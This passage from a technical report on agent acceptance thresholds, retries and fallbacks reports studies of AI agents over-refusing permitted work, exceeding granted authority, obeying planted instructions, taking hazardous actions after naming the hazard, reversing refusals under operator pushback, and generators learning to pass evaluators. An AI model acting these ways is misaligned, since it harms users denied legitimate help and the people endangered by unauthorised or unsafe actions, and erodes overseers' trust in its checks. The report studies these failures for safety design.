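If every candidate in the pool is bad, keeping the chance that any of them passes at 5% requires each to pass only 0.32% of the time when N = 16 and 0.16% when N = 32. If scores follow a bell curve, the threshold must rise from 1.64 standard deviations above the average bad candidate's score when N = 1 to 2.73 when N = 16 and 2.95 when N = 32. The increase is small because extreme scores are rare in a bell curve. It could be much larger with the heavy-tailed errors discussed in the previous section.

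The relevant N can include candidates from many pools. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) examines agents that propose changes to themselves and keep those that score well enough on a reused benchmark. In its analysis, an agent makes K useless proposals in each of t rounds. With a threshold of λ, a useless proposal passes if chance raises its score by more than about √(2λ) standard errors. The paper proves that if λ stays below ln(tK) by a fixed proportion, and the benchmark is large enough, the probability of accepting a useless change approaches 1 as the number of proposals grows.

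Suppose the threshold is three standard errors, which a useless change exceeds by luck about 0.135% of the time. After 1,000 independent proposals of useless changes, the chance that at least one has passed is 74%, and after 5,000 it is 99.9%. These probabilities are the same whether the proposals come in one large pool or many small ones. An administrator whose agent tests 16 commands on each of 300 tasks has 4,800 opportunities for a false acceptance, though the damage from each one may be limited to a single task.

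### Rho and Lee's adjusted threshold

Rho and Lee measured the effect of pool size in the film-review experiment described earlier, where their reward model is meant to score acceptable continuations above zero and unacceptable ones below. For each prompt, they drew N continuations from a 270-million-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 and took the one with the highest score. They counted a false acceptance if that score was above zero but the true score, given by the sentiment classifier, was below zero. False acceptances rose from 104 with one candidate to 210 with 32, but the average true score of the chosen continuation improved, so a developer who watched only the average would have missed the increase.

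Their remedy raises the threshold as N grows. They first collect scores on hard prompts, where the generator rarely produces anything acceptable. Let F(r) be the share of these scores at or below r. A single candidate fails a threshold of zero with probability F(0). The best of N candidates fails a threshold τ_N only if all N fail it, which has probability F(τ_N)ᴺ. Setting the two equal gives

F(τ_N)ᴺ = F(0), so F(τ_N) = F(0)^(1/N).

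With this threshold, the best of N candidates is no more likely to pass on a hard prompt than a single candidate was at zero. If F(0) is 0.95, the threshold for 16 candidates is the score that 99.68% of hard-prompt candidates fail to exceed. The final formula adds a floor:

τ_N = max{F⁻¹(F(0)^(1/N)), 0}.

F(0)^(1/N) is never smaller than F(0), so the first term is normally above zero already. The floor matters when every score collected on hard prompts is negative, because the first term is then negative too. Without the floor, the system would accept candidates that its own evaluator scores as unacceptable.

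| Candidates drawn so far | 4 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.260 | 0.380 | 0.599 | 0.698 | 0.748 |

The test of the adjusted thresholds used two batches of 16 continuations. After the first batch, the system accepts the best continuation if it scores above 0.599. Otherwise, the system draws 16 more and accepts the best of the 32 if it scores above 0.748.

| | One batch of 32, threshold 0 | Two batches of 16, adjusted thresholds |
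|---|---|---|
| Acceptable and passes | 1,539 | 1,053 |
| Unacceptable but passes (false acceptance) | 210 | 63 |
| Unacceptable and fails | 177 | 336 |
| Acceptable but fails (false rejection) | 74 | 548 |
| Share of acceptable winners that pass (recall) | 95.4% | 65.7% |
| Share of passing winners that are acceptable (precision) | 88.0% | 94.3% |

The adjusted thresholds cut false acceptances by 70%, but the system now rejects about a third of the acceptable winners. It uses the fallback on 44% of prompts instead of 13%, and in most of those cases the best continuation was acceptable. The same two-batch procedure with a threshold of zero produced 225 false acceptances, so drawing in two batches did not cause the improvement.

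Which thresholds are better depends on how much harm a false acceptance does. If an acceptable result is worth 1, a false acceptance −L and falling back 0, the totals are 1,539 − 210L for the zero threshold and 1,053 − 63L for the adjusted ones. The adjusted thresholds are therefore better when L is above about 3.3. At L = 1 the totals are 1,329 and 990. At L = 9 they are −351 and 486, so the zero threshold is worse than never acting.

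### What the adjustment leaves open

The formula controls the chance that a pool of 32 candidates passes on prompts like those used for calibration. To find their hard prompts, Rho and Lee drew 150 continuations for each of 500 prompts and tested whether the share that scored above zero was significantly below 5%. At their significance level, a prompt qualifies as hard only if at most one of its 150 continuations scores above zero.

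Which prompts count as hard therefore depends on scores from the same reward model that the threshold is meant to correct. If the model overrates a whole family of bad responses, many of them score above zero and the prompt doesn't count as hard. In the server example, a task would look easy if the evaluator gave high scores to every variant of deleting the home directory. This may be why 15.8% of the unacceptable winners still passed in the experiment, even though a single continuation from a hard prompt has less than a 1% chance of passing a threshold of zero.

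The calibration also relies on very few scores. If 149 of 150 hard-prompt scores are at or below zero, F(0) is about 0.993, and the threshold for 32 candidates is roughly the 99.98th percentile. About one score in 4,800 exceeds that threshold, so a few unusual continuations could change it substantially.

The experiment is small, with a generator that is tiny by current standards and no real labellers. The text reports 1,000 test prompts, but the counts for each method add up to 2,000. The percentages are unaffected, but 210 false acceptances would be 21% of 1,000 prompts and 10.5% of 2,000. Rho and Lee didn't compare their thresholds with other cutoffs at the same N, so the results show the effect of a higher threshold but not that the formula finds the best one.

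### Ranking above an absolute floor

The simplest hybrid discards everything below an absolute floor and ranks the rest. Kazoom, Gigi and colleagues (2026) use both steps in *RSRCC* to build a set of questions about changes in satellite images. For ambiguous cases, a language model compares a possible change with similar labelled examples and scores it. The pipeline ranks candidates and filters out those with low confidence. Discarding a doubtful image does little harm, so the floor can be strict.

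On the three pools, a floor of 0.90 followed by ranking selects the 0.97 and 0.91 commands and sends the bad pool to the fallback. Like the fixed rule, it rejects the good pool if the evaluator lowers every score by 0.15. A floor of 0.75 would accept that pool's best command, which now scores 0.82, and still reject the bad pool. But when the scores are accurate, the lower floor accepts a command with a true probability of 0.80, which has an expected value of −1.

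Ranking can also hide evidence that a fixed threshold is wrong. *When the Right Answer Is Missing* (2026) tested a model on menus of candidate answers, some of which did not contain the correct one. At a threshold of 0.5, the model accepted several conflicting arithmetic answers on 55 of 200 menus when asked in one way whether each answer was true, and on 3 when asked in another. Correct answers generally scored higher than incorrect ones, so taking the highest score would often have given the right answer, but it would have concealed the conflicts and still picked something when every answer was wrong. The paper instead recommends using the gap between the scores of correct and incorrect answers to choose a better threshold.

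When a task has many acceptable solutions, as most clean-up tasks do, several passes suggest that the pool contains acceptable commands. Suppose all acceptable commands pass the threshold and 5% of unacceptable ones do. In a pool of 32 with nothing acceptable, an average of 1.6 commands pass. If a fifth of the generator's commands are acceptable, the average is 7.7. An agent that acts only when at least five commands pass will act on 91% of pools from that generator and about 2% of pools with nothing acceptable. If it acted whenever at least one command passed, it would act on 81% of the pools with nothing acceptable. The agent should still rank the passing commands, because one chosen at random from the better generator's pools would be acceptable only 83% of the time.

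This rule fails when good solutions are rare. If 2% of commands are acceptable, about 48% of pools contain one, but the agent acts on fewer than 7% of pools. The rule also assumes that errors are independent. Five variations on deleting the home directory would satisfy it, so the agent would have to count distinct plans instead of commands.

A reference candidate deals with shifts more directly. The designer adds to each pool a command known to have about a 0.90 probability of being acceptable, and the agent accepts only commands that score higher. If the evaluator lowers every score in the good pool by 0.15, the reference falls to 0.75 and the same three commands still score higher. No command in the bad pool scores higher than the reference. Although the agent compares commands within a pool, the reference sets an absolute standard because the designer measured it against the overseer's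 judgment. The reject-all option in Rho and Lee's reward model serves a similar purpose during training.

The reference must suit the task, since a command that is 90% likely to be acceptable on one server may be reckless on another. Any shift in the evaluator's scores must also affect the reference and the other candidates equally. If the evaluator starts to overrate only unfamiliar commands, the score of a familiar reference won't change, so the unfamiliar commands will pass. A bad command is also more likely to beat the reference by chance as the pool grows, so the agent must require a larger margin for 64 candidates than for four.

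## Resampling when every candidate fails

The simplest fallback is resampling. If all four commands proposed for the shared server fail the acceptance check, the agent can request four more and repeat until one passes. One almost always will, but a command that passes this way may still be unacceptable.

### What a pass is worth

Let p be the share of the generator's candidates that are acceptable on a task. The evaluator passes acceptable candidates at rate s and unacceptable ones at rate f. Each draw then has a probability ps of producing an acceptable candidate that passes, and (1 − p)f of producing an unacceptable one that passes. The share of accepted candidates that is acceptable is

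ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

The number of tries doesn't appear in the formula, because the agent discards every failure and each new draw has the same chances as the first. The table uses s = 0.9 and f = 0.05, with a gain of 1 from a good command and a loss of 9 from a bad one.

| Share of commands that are acceptable (p) | Average tries until one passes | Accepted commands that are acceptable | Average value of running a command that passes |
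|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 95% | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 4.5 | 82% | −0.8 |
| 0.02 | 14.9 | 27% | −6.3 |
| 0 | 20 | 0% | −9 |

A pass multiplies the odds that a command is acceptable by s/f, which is 18 here. To meet a 90% standard, or odds of 9 to 1, the generator must therefore produce acceptable commands at least a third of the time. Drawing more commands cannot increase s/f, though a stricter threshold may.

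Iyengar gives an exact formula for an agent that may try N times. If the pass rate is q = ps + (1 − p)f, the agent ends up with an acceptable candidate with probability (ps/q) × (1 − (1 − q)ᴺ). N affects only the second factor, the chance that anything passes. When 2% of candidates are acceptable (p = 0.02), going from one try to 64 raises the chance that something passes from 7% to 99%, but 73% of the candidates that pass are still unacceptable.

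*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same result for s = 1 in a study of training data. It adds that a large sampling budget gives solutions with a very low pass rate a better chance of reaching the final dataset. Across a mix of tasks, late passes therefore come mostly from hard tasks, where p is low, so a pass on the fifteenth try deserves less trust than a pass on the first.

### Resampling programs until they pass their tests

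Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, gave the first full account of this problem and measured it on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. They used the original unit tests as the evaluator, then checked whether programs were really correct with the many more tests in the extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. They sampled at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+, using models ranging from early open ones to GPT-4o.

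With unlimited retries, accuracy cannot exceed the share of passing programs that are correct. This ceiling rose almost linearly with a model's single-attempt accuracy. For many of the weaker models, it was below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so they could never match GPT-4o by resampling. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, more than a tenth of the programs that passed were wrong.

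This is compatible with Iyengar's finding that wrong programs from stronger generators pass tests more often, since stronger generators write fewer wrong programs. At the rates given earlier, if Vicuna-7B were right 10% of the time and GPT-4o 87%, about 12% of Vicuna's passing programs would be wrong, compared with 4% of GPT-4o's.

The team then looked for the best limit on attempts. A correct program earned 1 point, running out of attempts earned 0, and a false acceptance carried a penalty of between 0 and 8 points. Computation carried no penalty. When the penalty for a false acceptance was 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models shown, and across the experiments it was often below ten. When the penalty was high enough, the best limit was zero, because even one attempt was too risky.

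The best limit was so low because most tasks were either easy or hard for a given model. The model solved the easy ones within a few attempts, so later passes came from hard tasks, where false acceptances were more common. False acceptances rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama models, whose best limits were much higher when the penalty for a mistake was small. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

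The paper also found that falsely accepted programs broke instructions about naming, line length and comments more often than correct programs did. A quick style check might therefore catch some of them, though the paper did not test this.

The setting favoured the evaluator in one respect, because the team removed tasks on which the original tests rejected correct programs. It also covered only short programming problems. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked for a similar problem in competition mathematics, where automatic checks compare only the final answer. Human annotators read the solutions step by step and marked those that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. Such solutions appeared with every model and sampling method tested, and drawing more samples did not make them rarer. Language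 models, including GPT-4o, were poor at spotting the flaws, so using one as a second check would not have solved the problem.

### When another draw costs more than it gains

Computation is not free in practice, and the economist Martin Weitzman worked out in the 1970s when a costly search should end. In his Pandora's box problem, a person pays to open boxes with random rewards inside, and can stop at any time and keep the best reward found. Kalayci and colleagues treat each draw from a language model as opening a box. If v is the reward of a new draw and c its cost, the fair-cap value τ is the number that satisfies

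E[max(v − τ, 0)] = c.

When the best reward so far equals τ, the expected improvement from one more draw equals its cost. If all the boxes are alike, the best strategy is to keep drawing until a reward reaches τ.

For rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected improvement over τ from one more draw is (1 − τ)²/2. If each draw deducts 0.02 from the reward, setting the two equal gives (1 − τ)² = 0.04, so τ = 0.8. One draw in five reaches 0.8, so the search takes five draws on average and deducts 0.10. The accepted reward averages 0.9, which leaves 0.8 after deductions. The expected net reward of the whole search therefore equals the fair cap.

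Kalayci and colleagues estimate the reward distribution from the draws so far and stop drawing when the best reward exceeds an optimistic estimate of the fair cap. They tested the method on 200 prompts with four generators and two reward models, replaying 960 stored responses per prompt in 100 random orders. When both methods averaged the same number of draws, it beat best-of-N in more than 54% of comparisons for most cost levels.

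Their best-known result is that adaptive stopping matched best-of-N with 15–35% fewer generations. It comes from a variant that stops at a target acceptance rate instead of at the fair cap. The acceptance rate, described in the previous section, measures closeness to the generator's 99th percentile. The saving applied to targets of 0.75 and above and was largest for the strictest ones.

Drawing one response at a time also makes people wait. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, allow at most two batches and draw the second only if its expected improvement outweighs the extra computation and time. In simulations that ignored waiting time, this method matched the quality of best-of-40 with 10.1% fewer generations. With perfect knowledge of the reward distribution, the saving would have been 25% with two batches and almost 49% with responses drawn one at a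 time. The saving disappeared when waiting was heavily penalized and large batches took no longer than small ones. If the server's disk is about to fill, one large batch may therefore be better than sampling in stages.

### Searching enough and finding something acceptable

The fair cap marks the point where further searching is no longer worthwhile, but the best candidate at that point may still be unacceptable. Suppose that on one server task, each command's chance of being acceptable is spread evenly between 0% and 50%, and the evaluator reports it exactly. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 9, the commands are worth between −9 and −4. If each draw subtracts 0.1, the fair cap is −5, so Weitzman's rule stops at the first command with at least a 40% chance of being acceptable. The agent is right to stop there and run that command if it has to run something, but if it can leave the disk alone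 without harm, it should not run the command.

In this rule, a fallback of known value F counts as a box that is already open. The agent draws only while both F and the best command so far are worth less than τ, then takes whichever of the two is worth more. Here F is 0 and τ is −5, so the agent should not draw at all.

On a better task, suppose the chances are spread evenly between 50% and 100%. The commands are worth between −4 and 1, and the fair cap is 0, which corresponds to a 90% chance of being acceptable. Three fallbacks lead to different behaviour:

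- If the administrator is at her desk and F is 0.5, the agent should ask her immediately, because searching is worth only 0.
- If stopping would make people postpone their work, so that F is −0.5, the agent should search. It should keep looking even after it finds a command with an 87% chance, since another draw costs 0.1 and gains about 0.17 on average. If it has to stop there, it should run that command, which is worth −0.3.
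- If the disk will fill and F is −4, the agent searches in the same way, but at a deadline it should run any command with at least a 50% chance.

The agent therefore needs a high threshold for ending the search early and a lower one for using a candidate it already has when the search must end. The cost formula from earlier gives the lower threshold.

In all these examples the agent knows the distribution, so fifty failures in a row would not change the fair cap. An agent that learns the distribution as it samples will update its estimate. In the method from Kalayci and colleagues, a run of poor scores lowers the estimated benchmark, which makes a poor candidate look closer to the best available. But if the agent needs an acceptable command, the same run of failures is a reason to distrust the next candidate that passes.

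### Repeated failure as evidence

A model in an appendix by Stroebl and colleagues, with settings taken from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, shows how quickly that trust should fall. In the model, 58% of tasks are easy and the rest are hard. The generator is right 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests pass every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. Bayes' rule then gives the following figures.

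| Attempt | Chance that the task is easy, given that all earlier attempts failed | Chance that a program passing now is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 84% |
| 2 | 17% | 58% |
| 3 | 3% | 42% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 38% |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the agent should accept a program that passes only if it is at least 50% likely to be correct. The agent should then stop after two attempts, even if a third would use no extra resources. If a wrong program does twice as much harm, the program must be at least 67% likely to be correct, and only the first attempt is worthwhile.

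The same calculation gives a retry limit for any mix of tasks. Let wᵢ be the share of tasks of type i, pᵢ the share of acceptable candidates on them and qᵢ their pass rate. After k failures, the chance that the next pass is acceptable is

Σ wᵢ(1 − qᵢ)ᵏ pᵢs / Σ wᵢ(1 − qᵢ)ᵏ qᵢ.

The agent should stop when this falls below the threshold from the cost formula, (L + F) / (L + G).

Suppose half of the generator's commands are acceptable on 90% of server tasks, but only 2% are acceptable on the other tasks. With the evaluator used above, a command that passes on the first attempt has a 94% chance of being acceptable. That chance drops to 92% on the third attempt, 89% on the fourth, 80% on the sixth and 45% on the tenth. The retry limit then depends on the fallback.

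| If the agent stops | F | Required chance | Attempts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The administrator frees the space herself | 0.5 | 95% | 0 |
| The disk stays nearly full, without harm | 0 | 90% | 3 |
| People postpone their work | −0.5 | 85% | 5 |
| The disk fills and long jobs fail | −4 | 50% | 9 |

These limits ignore the time and compute each draw takes, and accounting for them would lower the limits. Setting them also requires an estimate of how difficulty varies between tasks, because the average success rate can be very misleading. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, the model would solve 96% of them within ten attempts. The real figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

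Attempts should be counted per task, because an agent that can reset the count by rewording the request has no limit. When many tasks are in progress, stopping early also leaves more attempts for the others. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) compares retrying each task until it passes with Reset and Discard, which moves on without waiting for a task to pass. Reset and Discard solved more problems over a range of budgets, even when the evaluator made mistakes. False passes narrowed its lead, though, because they let the other method leave hard problems sooner. In a benchmark, a false pass saves computation, but on the server the agent would have run the wrong command.

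Failures across several tasks are stronger evidence of a problem with the generator or the evaluator than with any one task. In the example above, all three attempts fail on 21% of tasks. If tasks are independent, five consecutive tasks would all fail this way about 4 times in 10,000. After such a run, the designer should check whether an update has changed the generator or shifted the evaluator's scores.

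### Retries that change something

Once blind retries have reached their limit, another attempt is worthwhile only if it raises p or helps the evaluator tell good candidates from bad. The most common change is to add feedback, where the evaluator reports what was wrong with a candidate and the generator revises it.

Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026), in *Is Three the Magic Number?*, measured how much each repair improves results. They ran five tools for writing, testing and translating code, one of them in two versions, on three inexpensive models, with up to ten repairs. Here are the average percentage increases in completed tasks over the previous step for four of the set-ups.

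| Set-up | Repair 1 | Repair 2 | Repair 3 | Repair 5 | Repair 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat, writing tests | 266.7 | 92.2 | 11.5 | 5.9 | 0.0 |
| LDB, translating code | 31.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, tests in the first prompt | 4.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, tests only in the feedback | 871.4 | 11.0 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Most of the gain came in the first three or four repairs, and almost none after the fifth to seventh. The two versions of OpenCodeInterpreter show that the first repair can matter so much when the model hasn't seen the tests, because the feedback reveals what the program has to do. Feedback added little when the tests were already in the prompt.

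*Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation* (2025) reports a similar decline. It finds that the share of still-unsolved problems that each attempt solves falls exponentially, and it sets a limit of five attempts. But a falling success rate doesn't prove that feedback has stopped working. On the mixed server tasks above, the pass rate of blind retries falls from 43% on the first attempt to 9% on the tenth only because the easy tasks drop out.

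Comparing further repairs with a fresh start separates the two explanations. Adnan (2025) reports in *The Debugging Decay Index* that most models lose 60–80% of their debugging ability within two or three attempts, and that starting a new conversation at a well-chosen point can restore some of it. This suggests that leaving a failed attempt in the prompt can make later repairs worse.

Feedback from the evaluator also carries a risk that blind retries do not, because it can teach the generator how to pass as well as how to do the task. Suppose feedback raises p from 0.02 to 0.10, but the revised commands avoid whatever the evaluator objected to, so f rises from 0.05 to 0.25. The pass rate rises from 7% to 32%, but the share of passing commands that are acceptable rises only from 27% to 29%. Kiecker and colleagues counted completed tasks with automated checks, and note that such checks can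 miss errors in meaning. To find out whether feedback helps, a developer has to label the commands that pass after it as acceptable or not.

In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) tested feedback on an agent that operates a desktop. They took tasks that the agent could complete and added hazards, such as unrelated browsing history that it should not delete. A second model, the guardrail, checked each action before the agent took it. If the guardrail blocked an action, it explained why and the agent proposed another. The run ended after two failed retries.

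| | Completed safely | Completed unsafely | Stopped after retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the guardrail | 62.2% | 37.8% | – |
| With the guardrail | 62.2% | 33.3% | 4.4% |

These percentages come from 45 tasks, and very few outcomes changed. The guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe one, stopped another unsafe run, and stopped one run that had previously succeeded. Retries had little chance to help because the guardrail let most of the unsafe runs through. On actions sampled from these tasks, it chose the right label only half the time.

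Switching to a different generator helps if the new one does better on the tasks that the first one fails. Iyengar proves this condition for dividing a budget between two models. A better average score doesn't guarantee that the condition is met. Success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual problems had a correlation of 0.80, so the two tended to fail on the same problems. On the server, replacing a generator whose p is 0.02 with one whose p is 0.2 raises the value of a pass from 27% to 82%. If the new generator's p on that task is also 0.02, the value stays at 27%.

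Adding more judges can make a pass weaker evidence that a command is acceptable. Suppose 6% of unacceptable commands each convince 80% of judges and the rest convince none, while every acceptable command convinces 90%. A single judge passes 4.8% of unacceptable commands and 90% of acceptable ones. A majority vote in a large panel passes 6% and 100%. False passes rise by 25% and correct ones by only 11%, so a larger share of passes are false. Iyengar found this effect with language-model judges on competition mathematics, where a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges, but not on GPQA.

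The agent can also narrow the task by asking the generator for commands that remove only files people can download again, rather than for any way to free 200 gigabytes. If 60% of those commands are acceptable and the evaluator is unchanged, a command that passes has a 96% chance of being acceptable. The required chance also falls, because a mistake would cause a much smaller loss. Clearing the cache would meet this narrower request, but it would leave the administrator 160 gigabytes short of what she asked for.

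## Refusing, stopping and partial help

When retries run out, the agent can choose not to act. The argument for making this the standard fallback has three premises: inaction is always possible, it is never worse than an unacceptable action, and little is lost by choosing it. The first two premises are enough to justify inaction if every candidate is unacceptable. The third covers false rejections, where the agent should have accepted a candidate but little is lost because it didn't.

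### Testing the argument for doing nothing

All three premises are plausible for a chatbot that receives a request for harmful text, but less plausible for an agent halfway through a database migration or a robot holding a hot pan.

The chatbot can always decline, which leaves the world as it was. But suppose the administrator has asked an agent to move the research group's measurements to a new database, and half of the laboratory's instruments already write to the new one when every candidate for the next step fails. If the agent stops, the instruments will keep splitting the data between the two databases. Rolling back would take a series of commands that could erase new measurements. The robot has no neutral option either. It can freeze with the pan in the air, drop it, or put it down somewhere.

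The second premise is true by definition if "acceptable" means "no worse than doing nothing", but it can be false under an absolute standard. Suppose the best command for the migration would lose 20 measurements, which the administrator would never normally accept, while the split loses 50 an hour. After 24 minutes, stopping has done more damage than the command would have. Likewise, putting the pan on a wooden worktop leaves a scorch mark, but dropping it could burn someone. Refusing to write harmful text usually prevents the harm, but if someone has just breathed fumes from mixed cleaning products and asks what gas they made, a refusal could be worse than a mediocre answer.

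Refusing a malicious request loses nothing of value, but classifiers also flag legitimate requests. Refusing a request that the system could have fulfilled acceptably is called over-refusal. Suppose a chatbot receives 100 harmful requests and a million harmless ones, and its classifier flags 95% of the harmful ones and 1% of the rest. If the chatbot refuses everything flagged, it refuses 95 harmful requests and 10,000 harmless ones. This is worthwhile only if a harmful answer does at least 105 times as much damage as a needless refusal. That is reasonable to assume for instructions on making a weapon, but not for mild rudeness. For the migration and the pan, the harm from waiting also grows by the minute.

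Doing nothing is therefore a candidate like any other, with a value (F in the cost formula) that the designer has to estimate.

### Refusal and the scope of an action

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that developers made a category error when they carried refusal over from chatbots to agents. Harmful text does damage through its content, so withholding it prevents the damage. Whether an action is harmful often depends on whether the user authorised it, which the command doesn't show. For example, the same deletion command can be routine for one user and disastrous for another.

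Let A be the authority that the user granted and auth(a) the authority that action a exercises. Li and Zhao call an action aligned if it meets three conditions:

- It accomplishes what the user intends.
- It stays within the granted authority, so that auth(a) ⊆ A.
- It does not follow instructions that an attacker has planted, for example in a web page that the agent reads.

A test that records only whether the agent refused or complied cannot detect whether it exceeded its authority. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete old messages from one folder. The agent could use a tool that works on that folder or one that works on the whole account. It complies either way, but only the first tool keeps it within its authority. If the agent refused, it would delete nothing, when the user needed it to limit the deletion to one folder.

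The paper draws its evidence from three earlier studies. In one, models trained to resist planted instructions failed at the first step of 47–77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the untrained model. The trained models were also easier to exploit when an attack avoided familiar trigger words. When a planted instruction asked for a "demonstration" of account deletion, the untrained model refused, but a trained one complied in 78% of such attacks. In another study, frontier models without this training used no more authority than necessary on fewer than 15% of requests. They abstained in under 1.5% of cases, and when they erred, they tended to use too much authority. One reason is that narrow tools require the agent to specify a folder or an account, while broad ones need few details or none.

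Li and Zhao recommend least privilege, a principle from computer security that gives a program only the permissions its task requires. A monitor outside the model would compare each proposed action with the permissions the user granted, then permit it, narrow it or pass it to a person. This works only if somebody can write those permissions down, which Li and Zhao list as an open problem. An authorised action can also be unacceptable. For example, the monitor would let an agent with permission to clear the shared scratch directory do so even while running jobs were writing to it, so the monitor cannot replace the evaluator.

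### Tasks with and without a safe way to finish

If refusal and compliance are too crude a measure, a test has to show whether the task could have been done safely. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) presents such a test, with 1,249 items made by altering 157 records of agents using tools to vary the risk. In one record, for example, a user schedules a midnight shutdown of a computer running a video editor, and a variation replaces the editor with an intensive-care monitor. Each item stops at a critical moment, and the model being tested writes the next thought and action. A panel of three language models then judges whether the action is safe.

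An item has a safe path if at least one action both carries out the request as specified and avoids the risk. If no action does both, the agent has to question, change or decline the request. Where possible, the team wrote two versions of an item, one with a safe path and one without.

| Models | Unsafe actions with a safe path | Unsafe actions with no safe path |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 5.4–7.4% | 26.8–40.0% |
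| Other general open-weight models | 12.0–21.5% | 57.9–82.6% |

All 20 models acted unsafely more often when no safe path existed. In those cases, frontier models most often proposed an alternative (27–31% of responses), while the other open-weight models more often carried out the request. Frontier models rarely refused when a safe path existed. Models tuned for safety refused requests with a safe path more often than other open-weight models did. The judges agreed with people on the safety of 79% of actions in a validation sample, so the rates are approximate, but the gap in unsafe actions with and without a safe path is much too large to be judging error alone.

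Removing the chance for someone to review an action before it took effect made 45 of the 86 responses that were safe in the original scenario unsafe. In one case, models that had held back from sharing customers' personal data went ahead once the user had authorised the sharing in advance and become unavailable. A missing reviewer can justify a lower threshold when waiting does harm, as when a disk is about to fill. But in the data-sharing case, the data was just as sensitive as before, and losing the reviewer removed a safeguard.

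*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tests whole interactions, which average 14.7 turns. A simulated user pursues a permitted or prohibited goal and, in many of the attacks, adapts to the agent's replies. The benchmark has 35 scenarios, 22 families of attack, and "safe twins" (permitted versions of prohibited tasks). Here are preliminary results for five of the 13 models.

| Model | Unsafe completions | Permitted tasks completed | Over-refusals |
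|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2% | 94% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 72% | 17% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7% | 97% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 69% | 30% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 58% | 61% | 33% |

Models with more unsafe completions generally over-refused more too, so frequent refusals did not indicate safety. Claude Opus 4.6 was the main exception, with few unsafe completions but many needless refusals. Llama's completions and over-refusals add up to 107%, although each interaction has only one outcome, so the two rates cannot be shares of the same set of tasks. The benchmark counts a safe redirection as a correct refusal, so these rates don't show how often models offered a safe alternative.

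Asif and colleagues included the applicable policies in each agent's instructions, and the best models rarely violated them. This weakens Li and Zhao's claim that training cannot make actions safe, because that claim assumes the model never sees what the user has authorised. But even a 2% failure rate is a reason to keep an external check for irreversible actions.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on eleven household and laboratory tasks, each with a harmless instruction and a hazard in the scene. In one, someone asks a robot to put down a knife when the only free surface is a child's toy box. Each task appears in six settings, from a chat question about an imagined robot to step-by-step control of a simulated arm. In the main version, the only safe response is to decline and tell a person. If the model declines, a scripted operator pushes back up to three times.

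Models took the hazardous action in 14% of episodes in chat and 47% in the simulator. The three open-weight models accounted for the increase, reaching 80–90%, while the two GPT models stayed at or below 10% in every setting. In one task, which resembles the hot pan, the robot is holding a flammable aerosol over a hob it has just switched off, and the operator tells it to put the can down in front of it. Models did so in 13% of episodes when they gave a single answer and 47% when they controlled the simulated arm. Across all tasks, models had pointed out the hazard before 73% of their unsafe actions. For example, one planned to pour bleach into hydrochloric acid and mention the chlorine gas in its final report.

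Ten of the tasks also have a version with a safe way to finish. This table shows what models did when they controlled the robot step by step.

| Model | Acted unsafely | Finished safely | Declined or asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 38% | 31% | 31% |
| Kimi K3 | 42% | 34% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 66% | 23% | 11% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 16% | 84% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 16% | 84% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 3% | 53% | 44% |

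A score based only on unsafe actions would rank the GPT models first, although they missed the safe solution five times out of six. They also left 20% and 28% of the harmless control tasks unfinished, compared with 9–12% for the other models. Some of those failures came from the simulator, after a robot movement had failed. With only eleven simulated tasks, the differences between individual models are uncertain.

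### Options between acting and refusing

An agent can often do something useful without carrying out the full request. It can ask a question, do part of the task, suggest an alternative or give a less detailed answer. These options can also go wrong, so the evaluator has to score them like any other candidate.

In the disk example, the agent might ask the owner of the unused home directory whether it holds the only copy of anything. Suppose the scores are true probabilities, stopping has a payoff of 0, and asking subtracts 0.1 from the payoff. The other gains and losses are the same as before.

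| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Delete the home directory now | −1.90 |
| Stop | 0 |
| Clear the package cache and report how much space is still missing | 0.08 |
| Ask the owner, who knows the answer, and delete only if it is safe | 0.61 |
| Ask someone who always says yes, then delete | −2.00 |

Asking the operator a question is useful only if the answer depends on the facts. In SayDo, the operator's reassurances added no information about the hazard, yet models that had declined then complied in 22% of step-by-step episodes and about 10% of chat episodes. Claude Fable 5.2 followed the original instruction in only 2 of 220 step-by-step episodes, but complied after pushback in another 54. The GPT models never reversed a refusal. Alt suggests that an override should be required to acknowledge the specific hazard. An agent could apply the same rule to its own questions by asking "Does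 this directory hold the only copy?" instead of "May I continue?"

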